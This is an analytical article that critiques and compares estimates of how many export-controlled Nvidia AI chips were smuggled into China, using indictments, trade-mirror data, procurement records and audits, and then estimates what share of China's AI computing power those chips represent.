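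But even a huge scheme can go unnoticed for a long time. Gerut reports that an internal review at Supermicro in 2024 looked at 11 export transactions and found no evidence of diversion, although the alleged scheme was already under way. Cases also take time to become public. BIS asked Supermicro to stop shipments to Company-1 in August 2025, seven months before the indictment came out. Epoch AI's list would therefore omit any scheme that investigators were still looking into in April 2026.

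A rate of 10% is hard to believe. It would mean about $24 billion worth of servers had reached China without any public trace of the schemes behind them, more than the roughly $18 billion Chinese companies spent on lawful H20s. A rate of 80% seems too high for an agency with more leads than it can handle. The smuggling that remains hidden could equal two more schemes the size of Supermicro's, or five, and it could be spread across many smaller ones.

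### The same chips seen from inside China

If the diversion estimate is about right, sales inside China should roughly match it, since someone has to receive every chip that arrives. Epoch AI also estimated resale, using the CNAS method of multiplying the number of vendors by sales per vendor, with changes for 2025. It widened the range for the number of vendors to between 20 and 200, because fewer news reports that year gave a number, so it was unclear whether the market had grown or shrunk. It also allowed for much larger vendors while the H20 was banned, with about a 1% chance that a vendor was selling at a rate of more than 40,000 chips a year.

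Epoch AI also changed its model so that vendors' sales are partly correlated. Drawing each vendor's sales independently would make the total look too certain, because high and low values would mostly cancel out. Using a single draw to set the average for all vendors would make the total as uncertain as that one guess.

Much of the evidence for 2025 comes from a Financial Times report that at least $1 billion worth of Nvidia chips were smuggled into China over about three months. The figure is an estimate from contracts the newspaper reviewed, according to Export Compliance Daily's *$1 Billion of Advanced Nvidia Chips Smuggled to China Earlier This Year* (2025). The newspaper also relied on company filings and several people with direct knowledge of the deals, according to a Reuters summary, *Nvidia AI chips worth US$1 billion entered China despite U.S. curbs* (Singh, 2025). It reported that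 Chinese distributors began selling B200s in May to companies that supply data centres. Reuters could not verify the report.

Epoch AI converts the $1 billion to about 24,000 chips, or 44,000 H100e, by assuming that 55% were B200s. That is about $42,000 a chip, or about 30% above the manufacturer's price for the same mix. Smuggled chips usually sell for 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price, and at those prices $1 billion would buy only 16,000 to 21,000 chips, or 29,000 to 38,000 H100e.

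Even at 44,000 H100e, the sales the Financial Times found are about 9% of what Epoch AI estimates smugglers brought in during 2025. If they had continued at the same rate all year, they would have reached 176,000 H100e, a little over a third of Epoch AI's figure. This doesn't contradict the estimate, because the newspaper gave a minimum and can't have seen every contract, but it does show how much of the resale total is extrapolation.

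The resale model gives a median of about 700,000 H100e through the end of 2025, with a 90% interval of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

### Why the average is higher and narrower

| Epoch AI's estimate, through 2025 | Median H100e | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| From diversion | 530,000 | 180,000 to 1.6 million |
| From resale | 700,000 | 230,000 to 2.3 million |
| Combined | 660,000 | 290,000 to 1.6 million |

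To combine the two estimates, Epoch AI averages a draw from each simulation, giving more weight to the diversion estimate because indictments contain specific quantities. Oddly, the combined median is much closer to the resale estimate, which has less weight. The bottom of the combined interval is also higher than the bottom of either estimate's interval.

Both effects, the higher median and the rarer extremes, come from averaging skewed distributions, not from new evidence about smuggling. Suppose that each method gives 300,000, 500,000 or 1 million with equal probability, so the median of each is 500,000. If we draw one number independently from each method and average them, the median of the nine equally likely results is 650,000. An average of 1 million requires both methods to give 1 million, so its probability falls from one in three to one in nine. The probability of 300,000 falls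 by the same amount.

The narrower range is justified only if the two methods' errors are independent. If both methods always overestimated or underestimated together, averaging their results would not narrow the range.

The methods share some evidence. Five of the twelve diversion cases, totaling about 9,200 H100e, are also on Epoch AI's list of resales. A more important overlap may be that the Supermicro case and the Financial Times report describe many of the same servers. The $510 million of servers that prosecutors traced to China in spring 2025 would have sold for about $770 million to $1 billion at the usual markups, and the newspaper's $1 billion figure covers roughly the same months. Epoch AI notes that the newspaper repeatedly mentioned Supermicro's servers as popular on the black market, though it also mentioned Dell's and Asus's.

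Epoch AI averages the two estimates instead of adding them, so it doesn't count these chips twice. The biggest uncertainties are fairly separate, since an error in the detection rate doesn't obviously make an error in sales per vendor more likely. But reporters supplied much of the evidence for both estimates, and smugglers who avoid publicity would be missing from both. The same researchers also chose all the ranges, knowing the two estimates ought to agree.

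Picking one of the two methods at random in each draw would be more cautious, because it treats them as competing estimates and doesn't let their errors cancel. With Epoch AI's published intervals, this gives a median of around 600,000 H100e and a range of roughly 200,000 to 1.9 million, which seems to reflect the evidence more fairly. The agreement between the two methods' medians is mildly reassuring, but the top of each method's interval is nine or ten times the bottom, so they could easily have agreed by luck.

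### Three estimates by year

ChinaTalk made its own simulation for 2025, which took account of the H20 ban, the arrival of Blackwell chips and cases in the news. For 2024 it used the CNAS figure. The table gives medians, with 90% intervals in brackets where there is one:

| | CNAS | ChinaTalk | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips, 2024 | 136,000 (17,000–772,000) | From CNAS | 169,000 (66,000–440,000) |
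| Chips, 2025 | None | 216,000 (123,000–388,000) | 280,000 (110,000–751,000) |
| H100e, 2024 | 103,000 (13,000–599,000) | 140,000, from CNAS | 159,000 (64,000–419,000) |
| H100e, 2025 | None | 312,000 (176,000–565,000) | 480,000 (189,000–1,289,000) |
| H100e, both years | None | 452,000 (194,000–1,345,000) | 663,000 (294,000–1,593,000) |

The CNAS figures are as Epoch AI gives them, which is why 2024 shows 136,000 chips and not the 140,000 that people usually quote.

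The estimates differ partly over which chips smugglers prefer. For 2024, Epoch AI assumes that about 83% were H100s or H200s, compared with 67% in the CNAS model. For 2025, it assumes that about half were Blackwells, a larger share than ChinaTalk assumes. As a result, its 2025 median is about 30% higher than ChinaTalk's in number of chips but 54% higher in H100e. Epoch AI's higher Blackwell share is better supported, because the Financial Times report and the Supermicro indictment both describe large sales of B200s, which are Blackwell chips.

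Each of the three medians falls well inside the others' intervals for the same period, but this agreement is much weaker support than it would be if the studies were independent. ChinaTalk took its 2024 figure from CNAS, Epoch AI took half of its method from CNAS, and the 2025 estimates draw on the same two news stories.

The Supermicro allegations alone raised ChinaTalk's median estimate for 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000 H100e, although the number of chips actually smuggled had not changed. An estimate made with a method like Epoch AI's would have risen even more. At a 25% detection rate, the simplified calculation gives 612,000 H100e for both years with the Supermicro case and about 274,000 without it.

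Someone making that calculation in February 2026 would have used too high a detection rate, because the largest scheme now known was still secret. ChinaTalk's 90% interval for 2025, 176,000 to 565,000, looks too narrow, given that one indictment raised the estimate by 30%.

### What has come out since April

The known cases have changed a good deal since Epoch AI published its list. If Nvidia really has found all of Megaspeed's chips, the company's entry on the list should be zero, and the simplified total would fall from 612,000 to about 435,000 H100e.

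In November 2026, The Information's *How Jensen Huang’s Yearslong Ties to Alice Huang Enabled $7 Billion-Plus Nvidia* alleged a larger diversion, with at least $7.5 billion of Nvidia chips shipped through a network connected to Alice Huang, a former Megaspeed executive. The network moved about 240,000 banned chips into China, mostly H100s and H200s, according to Tom's Hardware's *Alice Huang reportedly instrumental in securing over $7.5 billion of Nvidia AI*. That is about 240,000 H100e, nearly as much as Epoch AI's whole list.

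EconoTimes' *Nvidia chips worth at least $7.5 billion reach China, YTN reports* (2026) says the network supplied either chips or access to their computing power, and that it isn't established how much hardware physically reached China. Grunewald attributes the 240,000 figure to two people who know Alice Huang, and says it is unclear how many of those chips were also among Megaspeed's purchases. Some of the chips may have arrived in 2026, after the period Epoch AI covers.

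Suppose, though, that all 240,000 were smuggled by the end of 2025 and that none were already on the list. After the same 20% reduction for inaccurate reporting, the known total would rise from 153,000 to about 345,000 H100e. At a 25% detection rate, that would imply a total of about 1.4 million H100e, but it would also fit the earlier total of 612,000 if the detection rate is now 56%. The discovery would rule out the lowest estimates, because the total can't be smaller than what investigators have found, but it wouldn't show whether they have now found most of the trade or whether the trade is twice as big as they thought.

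Some analysts believe the number of smuggled chips is far higher. Tom's Hardware's *Mass smuggling of up to 1.5 million Nvidia AI GPUs* reports a November 2026 claim that it could be as many as 1.5 million, drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts of power. The top of Epoch AI's interval is about 1.1 million chips through 2025. Another year of smuggling could explain part of the difference, but reaching 1.5 million would still require either very rapid smuggling in 2026 or a detection rate near the bottom of Epoch AI's range.

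## Checking the estimates against customs records and missing chips

Epoch AI's median estimate of 660,000 H100e depends heavily on guesses about undetected smuggling. Customs declarations, university purchase contracts and Nvidia's count of one customer's servers help check it, because people made those records for other reasons. None covers the whole trade, but we can ask how surprising each would be if 660,000 were right.

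### The gap in Malaysia's trade figures

A shipment between two countries should appear in official statistics twice, as an export from one and an import to the other. Researchers compare these "mirror" records to look for goods hidden from one of the customs services. Juniewicz made this comparison for servers in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, which is $3.2 billion more than the $0.6 billion of exports Malaysia recorded.

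Smugglers might deceive Malaysian customs and then tell Chinese customs the truth, because the exporter has much more to hide than the importer. The ban is American, and selling the chips inside China is legal. Malaysia gave exporters another reason to lie in 2025, when it began to require permits for shipping AI chips of US origin, according to Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026).

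Two seizures show how false labels can hide AI hardware from customs records. In June 2026, Malaysian customs officers at Kuala Lumpur's airport found 72 servers declared as "computer components" (The Straits Times' *Malaysian Customs seizes AI chips worth $16.7m at Kuala Lumpur airport* (2026)). The October shipment that Fortune describes was falsely labelled as electric components. If these shipments had reached China, Malaysia would have recorded exports of parts, while China could have recorded imports of servers. But officials said only that both were going to somewhere else in Asia, so neither is a confirmed case of smuggling to China.

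Mirror records also differ for reasons other than chip smuggling. The New York Fed finds large discrepancies between American and Chinese records of trade between the two countries, partly because US imports are under-reported. The gap has grown sharply since the first trade war, by $25 billion in one year alone. Tariffs presumably explain much of this, since they give American importers a reason to understate what they buy.

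Some innocent explanations can account for only a small part of the Malaysian gap. Importing countries usually include freight and insurance in a shipment's value and exporting countries usually don't, but this typically adds only a few percent, and China's figure is more than six times Malaysia's. Goods that leave in December and arrive in January are counted in different years, but that can't explain much of a gap over two full years.

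Routing is a more serious possibility. Importing countries usually record where goods were made, while exporting countries record the next destination they know of. If a company assembles a server in Malaysia and sells it through Hong Kong, China may record an import from Malaysia while Malaysia records an export to Hong Kong. Goods that only pass through a Malaysian port may not enter Malaysia's export figures at all. If the gap was just as large before the chip controls, or if there is a similar gap in Malaysia's server trade with other countries, routing would be the more likely explanation.

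Some or all of the servers may have held H20s, which were legal to sell to China until April 2025, rather than controlled chips. Chinese buyers spent roughly $18 billion on H20s. Less than a fifth of that amount would account for the whole gap if it was routed through Malaysia but missing from Malaysia's export figures. A lawful exporter would have no reason to mislabel H20 servers, but routing differences could produce the gap without any mislabeling.

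If the whole $3.2 billion was controlled chips, their number depends on the price:

| Assumed price | Chips | H100e |
|---|---|---|
| $400,000 per eight-chip H100 server, as one Chinese company paid in 2024 | 64,000 | 64,000 |
| $300,000 per eight-chip H100 server, as vendors advertised in 2024 | 85,000 | 85,000 |
| The Supermicro mix, half of it B200s, at the manufacturer's prices | 102,000 | 181,000 |

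The October seizure supports the highest price. Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia seizes $12 million worth of advanced AI chips* reports 30 servers, or about $400,000 each. The servers seized in June were worth less than half as much each, though they may have held fewer or older chips. Chinese importers pay value-added tax on the declared value, which gives them a reason to understate it. The real number of chips could therefore be higher than the table suggests.

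The gap is therefore at most about 64,000 to 181,000 H100e at these prices, or 10% to 27% of Epoch AI's median. That would be a plausible share for one of several routes, since the servers in the Supermicro case, for example, allegedly went through Taiwan and Thailand. Adding the middle of Epoch AI's range for that case, about 106,000 H100e, gives 170,000 to 287,000 H100e for the two routes together. This total assumes that the two don't overlap and that the Malaysian gap consists of controlled chips, but it doesn't require a guess about how much smuggling investigators miss.

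The trade data makes a total far below 200,000 H100e harder to believe. It shouldn't change the median estimate, because a gap of this size would be unsurprising whether the total was 400,000 or a million.

Customs records from more countries don't yet settle how many chips have been smuggled. Epoch AI's *AI chips* describes a database that uses customs and production data to estimate where the world's AI chips are. The database places about 10% of the computing power acquired since 2022 in China, including chips that China makes itself. But 660,000 H100e was only about 3% of the world's stock at the end of 2025, so an error of one percentage point in China's share would equal about 220,000 H100e.

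### Fifty-six chips and fifty shipments

C4ADS (2026), the research group that searched procurement documents for The New York Times in 2024, looked for individual chips in public records. It found that Chinese universities and research institutions bought at least 56 restricted chips, worth $1.7 million, between July 2025 and mid-January 2026. It also found 50 shipments of restricted chips, worth about $13.4 million, in trade records for 2023 to 2025. These shipments went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China.

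The universities paid about $30,000 per chip. At that price, the 50 shipments would hold about 450 chips, bringing the total to roughly 500. In Epoch AI's model, smugglers brought in about 450,000 chips in 2024 and 2025, around 900 times as many.

C4ADS's search could only find a small part of the trade, so its count doesn't show that Epoch AI's estimate is 900 times too high. The Hao Global case alone involved 1,776 chips, more than three times everything C4ADS found. Universities and state institutes publish their purchase contracts, but private companies, which presumably buy most of the chips, generally don't. C4ADS also counted only chips that the documents mention explicitly, and its *Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips* explains that buyers often include the chips in large orders covering many products.

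Shipping records have the same problem. All Eyes on Wagner's *China gets Nvidia GPU for the AI race through Vietnam and Malaysia* (2025) describes a shipment flown to China and labelled "GeForce NVIDIA H100". No such product exists, since GeForce is Nvidia's brand for gaming hardware and the H100 is a data-centre chip. A search for "H100" would find that record but miss one labelled only "GeForce" or "computer components".

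The count may also include some chips that nobody smuggled. In one contract, a state telecommunications institute bought four A100s from a supplier that was not an authorised Nvidia distributor, but those chips could have entered China before the ban. Shanghai Maritime University had requested two A800s and ten gaming cards but had not yet awarded a contract for them. The documents are better evidence that institutions with military ties can get Nvidia hardware than that the hardware was smuggled. In November, *Blacklisted Chinese universities procured Nvidia chips, records show* (Yang, 2026) reported further evidence of such purchases.

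C4ADS rightly says that its findings "almost certainly understate" the volume of smuggling, but not by how much. Finding 56 chips is consistent with public contracts naming one in a hundred smuggled chips or one in ten thousand, so the findings shouldn't change Epoch AI's median estimate.

The 50 shipments average about $268,000 each, slightly less than the price of one eight-chip server. At eight chips per shipment, moving the 280,000 chips that Epoch AI estimates for 2025 would have taken 35,000 shipments, or nearly a hundred a day. If the estimate is about right, most of the chips must have travelled in much larger loads, and someone must have bought servers by the hundred or thousand to fill them.

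### Nvidia's count of Megaspeed's chips

Grunewald reports that the Singapore company Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, worth at least $4.6 billion, between 2023 and November 2025. It rented computing power to Alibaba and other Chinese companies from data centres in Southeast Asia. When New York Times reporters visited its Singapore office in 2025, they found two employees.

In late 2025, Nvidia audited Megaspeed at the US government's request. Its staff found servers and racks containing about 86,000 chips, which left about 50,000 unaccounted for. Epoch AI estimates that the missing chips were mostly Blackwells, worth about $1.7 billion in total and equal to 111,000 H100e.

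Nvidia has since said that it identified "substantially" all of Megaspeed's chips, and Jensen Huang said that it "counted every one". But according to Grunewald, Nvidia hasn't said how many chips it found in the additional warehouses it visited. Megaspeed has categorically denied smuggling.

The shortfall may have an innocent explanation. Prokerala's *Nvidia halted Megaspeed sales after chip checks* (2026) reports that Huang told the Senate the boxed equipment in Megaspeed's data centres was awaiting installation. A company that buys servers faster than it can find space and power for them will have a lot in storage. But leaving $1.7 billion of hardware in boxes for a year would waste about $340 million of its value, if Megaspeed expected the chips to last five years.

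Two of the eight data-centre operators that Nvidia said it had visited denied having Megaspeed's servers. The denials don't prove that the chips were elsewhere, because an operator that leases space to an intermediary may not know who owns the machines in it. Still, officials can't rely on an inventory when they don't know where a quarter of the inspections took place.

Nvidia may also have lacked a complete list of the chips it needed to count. *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes imports, found by Bloomberg, that were made after Nvidia says it cut the company off. At the average price of Megaspeed's purchases, those imports amount to about 23,000 chips. Some may already have been on order, and server makers may have supplied others without Nvidia's knowledge. In that case, Nvidia could truthfully say it had counted every chip it knew about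 and still have missed thousands.

At least one rack that may be linked to this dispute seems to have reached China. *Restricted NVIDIA chips were installed at a Chinese data center* (Bonifacic, 2026) reports that Bloomberg traced a rack of GB300s, Nvidia's recent Blackwell hardware, from a data centre linked to former Megaspeed executive Alice Huang back to the Taiwanese manufacturer Gigabyte. Chinese financing documents list such a rack as security for a $14 million loan (EconoTimes, *Gigabyte Says Blackwell Racks Were Shipped to Malaysia Under an Export License*, 2026). Gigabyte says it shipped the server to Malaysia (TechSpot, *Gigabyte says server with banned Nvidia chips found in Shanghai was shipped*, 2026).

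One rack holds only 72 chips, so it adds almost nothing to the total. But it suggests that an export licence for Malaysia isn't enough to keep a rack there, and that Nvidia's largest systems aren't too heavy to move to China.

A list of serial numbers, matched against the manufacturers' shipping records and checked on working machines, would largely settle how many of Megaspeed's chips are missing. The company has announced its own audit to account for all its restricted chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes*. It may have to do this while moving equipment, because DayOne, a large data-centre operator, has cut ties with Megaspeed's Malaysian unit, Speedmatrix, since the US government blacklisted it (Malaysiakini's *Data centre giant cuts ties with Megaspeed's M'sian unit amid Nvidia controversy* (2026)).

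For now, Nvidia's statement should lower Epoch AI's estimate a little. Epoch AI's middle assumption was that 25,000 of the missing chips went to China. If 10,000 is now a better guess, even allowing for Nvidia's interest in finding every chip, the simplified diversion calculation falls from 612,000 H100e to just over 500,000. The combined median would fall less, to perhaps 600,000, because the resale estimate doesn't depend on Megaspeed.

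### The report of 240,000 chips

The largest alleged smuggling operation so far suggests that Epoch AI's estimate may be too low. The Information reported that a network connected to Alice Huang moved about 240,000 banned chips, worth at least $7.5 billion, into China. If that is right, this one network moved more than half as many chips as Epoch AI estimates were smuggled in total in 2024 and 2025.

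The count and the value are consistent, since together they imply a price of about $31,000 per chip. That is a plausible wholesale price and almost exactly what Epoch AI's figures imply for the Supermicro servers. This is only weak confirmation, because someone may have calculated the number of chips from the dollar value.

The missing Megaspeed chips could make up only a small part of the 240,000. Nvidia found 86,000 of Megaspeed's 136,000 chips in Southeast Asia, so at most about 50,000 could have been in China at the time, and at least 190,000 would have had to come from other purchases. The 240,000 probably includes far fewer than 50,000 of the missing chips, because those were mostly Blackwells and the network reportedly dealt mostly in H100s and H200s.

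But the $7.5 billion may include chips that stayed abroad for remote access, which was Megaspeed's main business. If all $4.6 billion of Megaspeed's imports are part of the total, only $2.9 billion remains, or about 93,000 chips at the same average price.

The Malaysian trade figures are also hard to reconcile with the full allegation. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia over two years, about half of the alleged $7.5 billion. Even if every one of those servers came from this network, the rest must have come through other countries, arrived outside those two years, entered under false declarations or stayed abroad. Smugglers do use other countries, so this doesn't refute the allegation, but Malaysia can't have been the only route unless importers badly misdeclared what they brought in.

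Documents support a much smaller number. i24NEWS reports that firms tied to Alice Huang listed $270 million of AI servers in China while the US government was investigating chip diversion. At $31,000 per chip, that would be fewer than 9,000 chips, or under 4% of the alleged total. Some of the servers may not have held banned chips.

Even a partly correct report would be strong evidence that investigators knew about much less than 80% of the smuggling when Epoch AI made its list in April. If they had known about 80%, the simplified calculation would leave only 38,000 H100e undiscovered. This network alone would account for more than that if a fifth of its 240,000 chips were smuggled by the end of 2025 and were not on the list. The lowest totals in Epoch AI's range therefore look less likely, and the median should go up. The increase should be modest because the allegation rests mainly on two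 people's accounts. It might be enough to cancel the reduction for Megaspeed.

### Other findings from late 2026

A Chinese national also faces charges over 917 smuggled servers, Tom's Hardware reports. If each held eight chips, that would be about 7,300 chips. If this is a new case, it would be the fourth largest on Epoch AI's list. It shouldn't change the median estimate, which already assumes that most smuggling is still undiscovered and that cases of this size will come to light.

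Nanos and colleagues at the semiconductor research firm SemiAnalysis give a much higher figure. They say their data shows more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips in China. The Supermicro servers need over 100 megawatts for about 80,000 chips, or 141,000 H100e. At that ratio, 1.5 gigawatts would roughly equal up to 1.2 million chips, or 2.1 million H100e, if the mix of models was the same.

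The 2.1 million H100e estimated from SemiAnalysis's data is more than three times Epoch AI's median of 660,000 and above the top of its 90% interval. Some of the difference may be chips smuggled in 2026, and the estimate would be lower if more of the chips were H100s, which provide less computing for the same power. But even half of 2.1 million would be far above Epoch AI's median, so the data is a reason to take seriously totals of a million H100e or more. How far it should raise the median depends on how SemiAnalysis knows that the chips are in China and not in data centres abroad that serve Chinese customers.

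## What share of China's computing power was smuggled

Epoch AI estimates that smuggled chips made up roughly a third of the computing power in China at the end of 2025. Grunewald and Fist give shares of 6% and 10%. These figures conflict less than they seem to, because the researchers divided by different things:

| Estimate | Smuggled amount | Divided by | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grunewald and Fist | About 140,000 chips in 2024 | Inference capacity China acquired in 2024 | 6% (1–30%) |
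| Grunewald and Fist | About 140,000 chips in 2024 | Training capacity China acquired in 2024 | 10% (1–40%) |
| ChinaTalk | 452,000 H100e through 2025 | Everything Chinese companies can use, including rented chips | 16% |
| ChinaTalk | 452,000 H100e through 2025 | Hardware in China | 25% |
| Epoch AI | 660,000 H100e through 2025 | Hardware in China | About a third |

ChinaTalk published the amounts but not the two percentages, which come from dividing them.

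### One year's acquisitions

Grunewald and Fist compared smuggled chips with the other AI chips that China acquired in 2024, mainly Nvidia's H20s and Huawei's Ascends. They left out chips China already owned and chips its companies rented abroad. Smuggled chips make up a smaller share of inference capacity than of training capacity because the H20 has slow arithmetic but fast memory. A million H20s, the number Reuters reported for 2024, add far more to China's inference capacity than to its training capacity.

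A rough calculation gives about the same training share. Huawei obtained enough dies from TSMC for about 940,000 Ascend 910Cs (the middle of Grunewald and Fist's range), or 720,000 H100e. The H20s add 150,000 H100e and the smuggled chips about 103,000, so the smuggled share is just under 11%. Counting Ascends made by SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, would lower it a little.

Nearly three quarters of that total is chips that Huawei could have assembled from TSMC's dies, but it may have finished far fewer in 2024. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* cites a report that Huawei made 200,000 Ascend 910Bs that year, equal to about 67,000 H100e. Replacing the 720,000 with 67,000, while keeping the number of smuggled chips the same, raises the smuggled share to 32%.

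Grunewald and Fist expected the share to rise in 2025, after the US restricted the H20, and it probably did. ChinaTalk's median estimate for smuggling that year is 312,000 H100e. If a million of the 1.5 million H20s arrived in 2024, the rest added about 75,000 H100e in 2025. Huawei could have added anywhere from 154,000 H100e, if it made the 200,000 chips that BIS gave as its maximum, to about 500,000, if all the 910Cs in ChinaTalk's count date from that year. Other Chinese chipmakers added at most 204,000. On these figures, smuggling supplied between 29% and 58% of the computing power that China added in 2025.

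### The hardware in China

ChinaTalk adds up four sources of computing power:

| Source | H100e | 90% interval | Share of total | Share of hardware in China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lawful imports | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 | 16% | 25% |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 194,000–1,345,000 | 16% | 25% |
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000–1,100,000 | 32% | 50% |
| Remote access | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1,800,000 | 36% | – |
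| Total | 2,842,000 | 1.8–4.8 million | 100% | 100% |

The lawful imports include about 22,000 H100e of chips from AMD, Nvidia's American rival.

If Epoch AI's 660,000 H100e replaces ChinaTalk's figure for smuggling, the smuggled share of hardware in China rises from 25% to 33%. The difference between "a quarter" and "a third" therefore comes almost entirely from the estimates of smuggling, and the two groups roughly agree about everything else. Smuggling is also the most uncertain of the three domestic sources. If the other amounts are right, ChinaTalk's interval for smuggling implies a share between 12% and 50%.

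Epoch AI's list of known smuggling cases comes to almost 300,000 H100e, which it describes as a quarter of what China legally imported or produced. That is a fifth of all the hardware once the smuggled chips are included in the total. Shares calculated from Epoch AI's ownership database can be misread in the same way. When Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) announced the database on 6 April, the database's Chinese total contained only official sales and Huawei's chips. Epoch AI added smuggled chips on 30 April. Dividing 660,000 by the earlier total gives around 60%, which overstates the smuggled share because that total leaves out the smuggled chips.

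Smuggled chips make up a much smaller share of China's total when measured by number of chips instead of H100e. ChinaTalk estimates that about 378,000 chips were smuggled, which is about 8% of the 4.6 million AI accelerators that CSIS estimates are in China. The average smuggled chip provides about 1.2 H100e of computing power, compared with about 0.3 for the average lawful or Chinese-made chip, because many of those are H20s or older Ascends.

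### Whether to count rented chips

The 16% figure includes remote access, the least certain part of ChinaTalk's sum. ChinaTalk estimated remote access by listing data centres abroad that Chinese companies are known to use, assigning each a range of possible sizes, and applying a multiplier to account for undiscovered ones. The biggest uncertainty is a cluster in Johor, Malaysia, that Oracle runs for ByteDance, TikTok's owner. ChinaTalk asked all four major American cloud providers what share of their computing power serves Chinese firms, and none would say.

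King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, gives a much wider range, from 670,000 to 9 million H100e. The upper figure is everything that Chinese companies could rent. King starts with the 20 million H100e sold worldwide from 2022 to 2025, then removes sales to China, sales to companies that don't rent chips out, and capacity that American AI labs already use. Other customers also rent those chips, so China can't be using close to 9 million. King thinks the true amount is probably near the lower figure, which comes from reported deals. If remote access were 670,000 H100e, ChinaTalk's estimate of the smuggled share would be 18% instead of 16%.

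The US government may not know the amount either. In August, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* that a US agency was still mapping how Chinese AI firms lawfully rent chips overseas.

Rented chips don't belong in a calculation of how much of the hardware in China was smuggled, but they do belong in an estimate of what share of their computing power Chinese AI companies would lose if smuggling stopped, because they could still train models on chips rented in countries such as Malaysia. This second share could rise without any more smuggling. If the November 2026 rule on remote access halved the rented total in ChinaTalk's estimate, the smuggled share would rise from 16% to 19%.

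In November 2026, Grunewald judged that smuggled and remotely accessed chips together "probably make up almost half" of China's AI computing power. ChinaTalk's amounts give 52%, and substituting King's lower figure for remote access gives 45%, so the judgment fits both. Either way, most of the combined total is rented, and renting was generally lawful at the time, so the combined share shouldn't be read as an estimate of smuggling.

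### An estimate from demand

A second ChinaTalk article estimated the total from the work that Chinese AI systems do and got almost the same result, about 2.8 million H100e. The two authors didn't compare numbers until both had finished.

To estimate demand, ChinaTalk calculated that answering users, ranking videos, running surveillance systems and other inference would keep 237,000 H100e busy around the clock. Inference chips often sit idle between requests, so it assumed they are busy 55% of the time, which raises the number needed to 431,000 H100e. For training, it took the computing time DeepSeek disclosed for its V3 model, raised it by half because labs may understate their use, and extrapolated to other developers. That gave 298 million H100e-hours a year, which requires another 128,000 H100e if training clusters run for about four months a year at 80% utilisation.

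Together these come to about 558,000 H100e. ChinaTalk assumed that only 20% of all the chips China has bought are in use at a given moment, so it multiplied the 558,000 by five to reach its final estimate of 2.8 million. Assuming 10% would give a total of 5.6 million, and 30% would give 1.9 million.

This last step also seems to count some idle chips twice, because the 558,000 already includes inference chips that are idle between requests and training chips that are idle between runs. The average number in use at any moment is more like 271,000, made up of the 237,000 for inference and, if training hours are spread over the year, 34,000 for training. Dividing 271,000 by 20% gives about 1.4 million H100e, half the published total. The 2.8 million would still be right if 20% meant the share of chips that are in service at all, but then four fifths of China's chips would be in transit, in storage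 or held in reserve.

Some chips do sit unused. ChinaTalk's *China's Weird Chip Surplus, Explained* describes how companies and local governments with little expertise rushed to buy chips and put them in scattered, low-quality data centres, some of them in places without customers. But unused chips are unlikely to make up 80% of the stock.

ChinaTalk's *No Jensen, Not All Compute is Created Equal* later gave the combined result as 2.5 to 2.8 million. The agreement between the two methods only weakly supports that range, because equally reasonable assumptions could have halved or doubled the demand estimate. The demand estimate also doesn't show what share was smuggled, since a chatbot needs the same computing power whether or not its chips were smuggled.

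### Chinese-made chips

Chinese-made chips make up half of the hardware in ChinaTalk's total, so errors in counting them matter a lot. Huawei accounts for about 700,000 of their 904,000 H100e, from an estimated 600,000 Ascend 910Bs and 650,000 910Cs since the start of 2024. The rest comes from companies such as Alibaba's chip unit T-Head, Cambricon and Baidu's Kunlunxin.

Other estimates of Huawei's output are far lower. McGuire describes 800,000 chips in 2025 as double the highest public estimate, and BIS put the maximum for that year at 200,000. If Huawei made only 200,000 910Bs in 2024 and 200,000 910Cs in 2025, its chips would equal about 221,000 H100e, and the smuggled share of hardware in China would rise from 25% to 34%.

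Estimates can differ this much because a finished chip needs more than dies. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* argues that SMIC could produce several million Ascend dies without devoting most of its advanced capacity to them. But each chip also needs high-bandwidth memory, which is scarce in China, and Epoch AI considers memory Huawei's main constraint until about 2028. Counting dies therefore tends to overstate Huawei's output and understate the smuggled share.

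ChinaTalk counts the Ascend chips that Huawei built from TSMC dies as Chinese-made, but Huawei reportedly got those dies by using a front company to evade US rules. If all 650,000 of the 910Cs used TSMC dies, they and the smuggled chips would together make up 52% of the hardware in China. That is an upper limit, since SMIC made some of the dies. Still, the share of China's computing power that depends on evading the controls may be much larger than the smuggled share.

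The smuggled share depends less on the performance of Huawei's chips. If the 910C delivers 60% of an H100's performance, as DeepSeek's researchers found, rather than the 77% its specifications imply, the share rises only from 25% to between 26% and 27%.

The H20 makes a bigger difference, because its rating of 0.15 H100e understates its value for inference. If each H20 counted as one H100, lawful imports would grow by about 1.27 million H100e, and the smuggled share would fall to 15%. That figure is somewhat too low, because smuggled H200s and B200s also have faster memory than an H100 and should also be rated higher for inference.

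None of these totals subtracts chips that have broken down. This doesn't affect the smuggled share if all kinds of chip fail at the same rate. But smuggled chips might fail more often, or stay broken for longer, because Nvidia won't service them. If a fifth of the smuggled chips had stopped working and no other chips had, the smuggled share would be 21%.

### The Chinese government's total

China publishes its own figure for "intelligent computing capacity". CCPIT's *China ranks second globally in intelligent computing power* (2026) gives it as 1.59 million petaflops at the end of 2025, from the National Data Administration's annual report on digital development. A petaflop is a million billion calculations per second, but the number of H100s this represents depends on the precision of the calculations. An H100 performs about 0.99 petaflops at 16-bit precision and about 1.98 at 8-bit:

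| If the official total is for | H100e | Smuggled share, ChinaTalk's estimate | Smuggled share, Epoch AI's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit operations | 1.61 million | 28% | 41% |
| 8-bit operations | 0.80 million | 56% | 82% |

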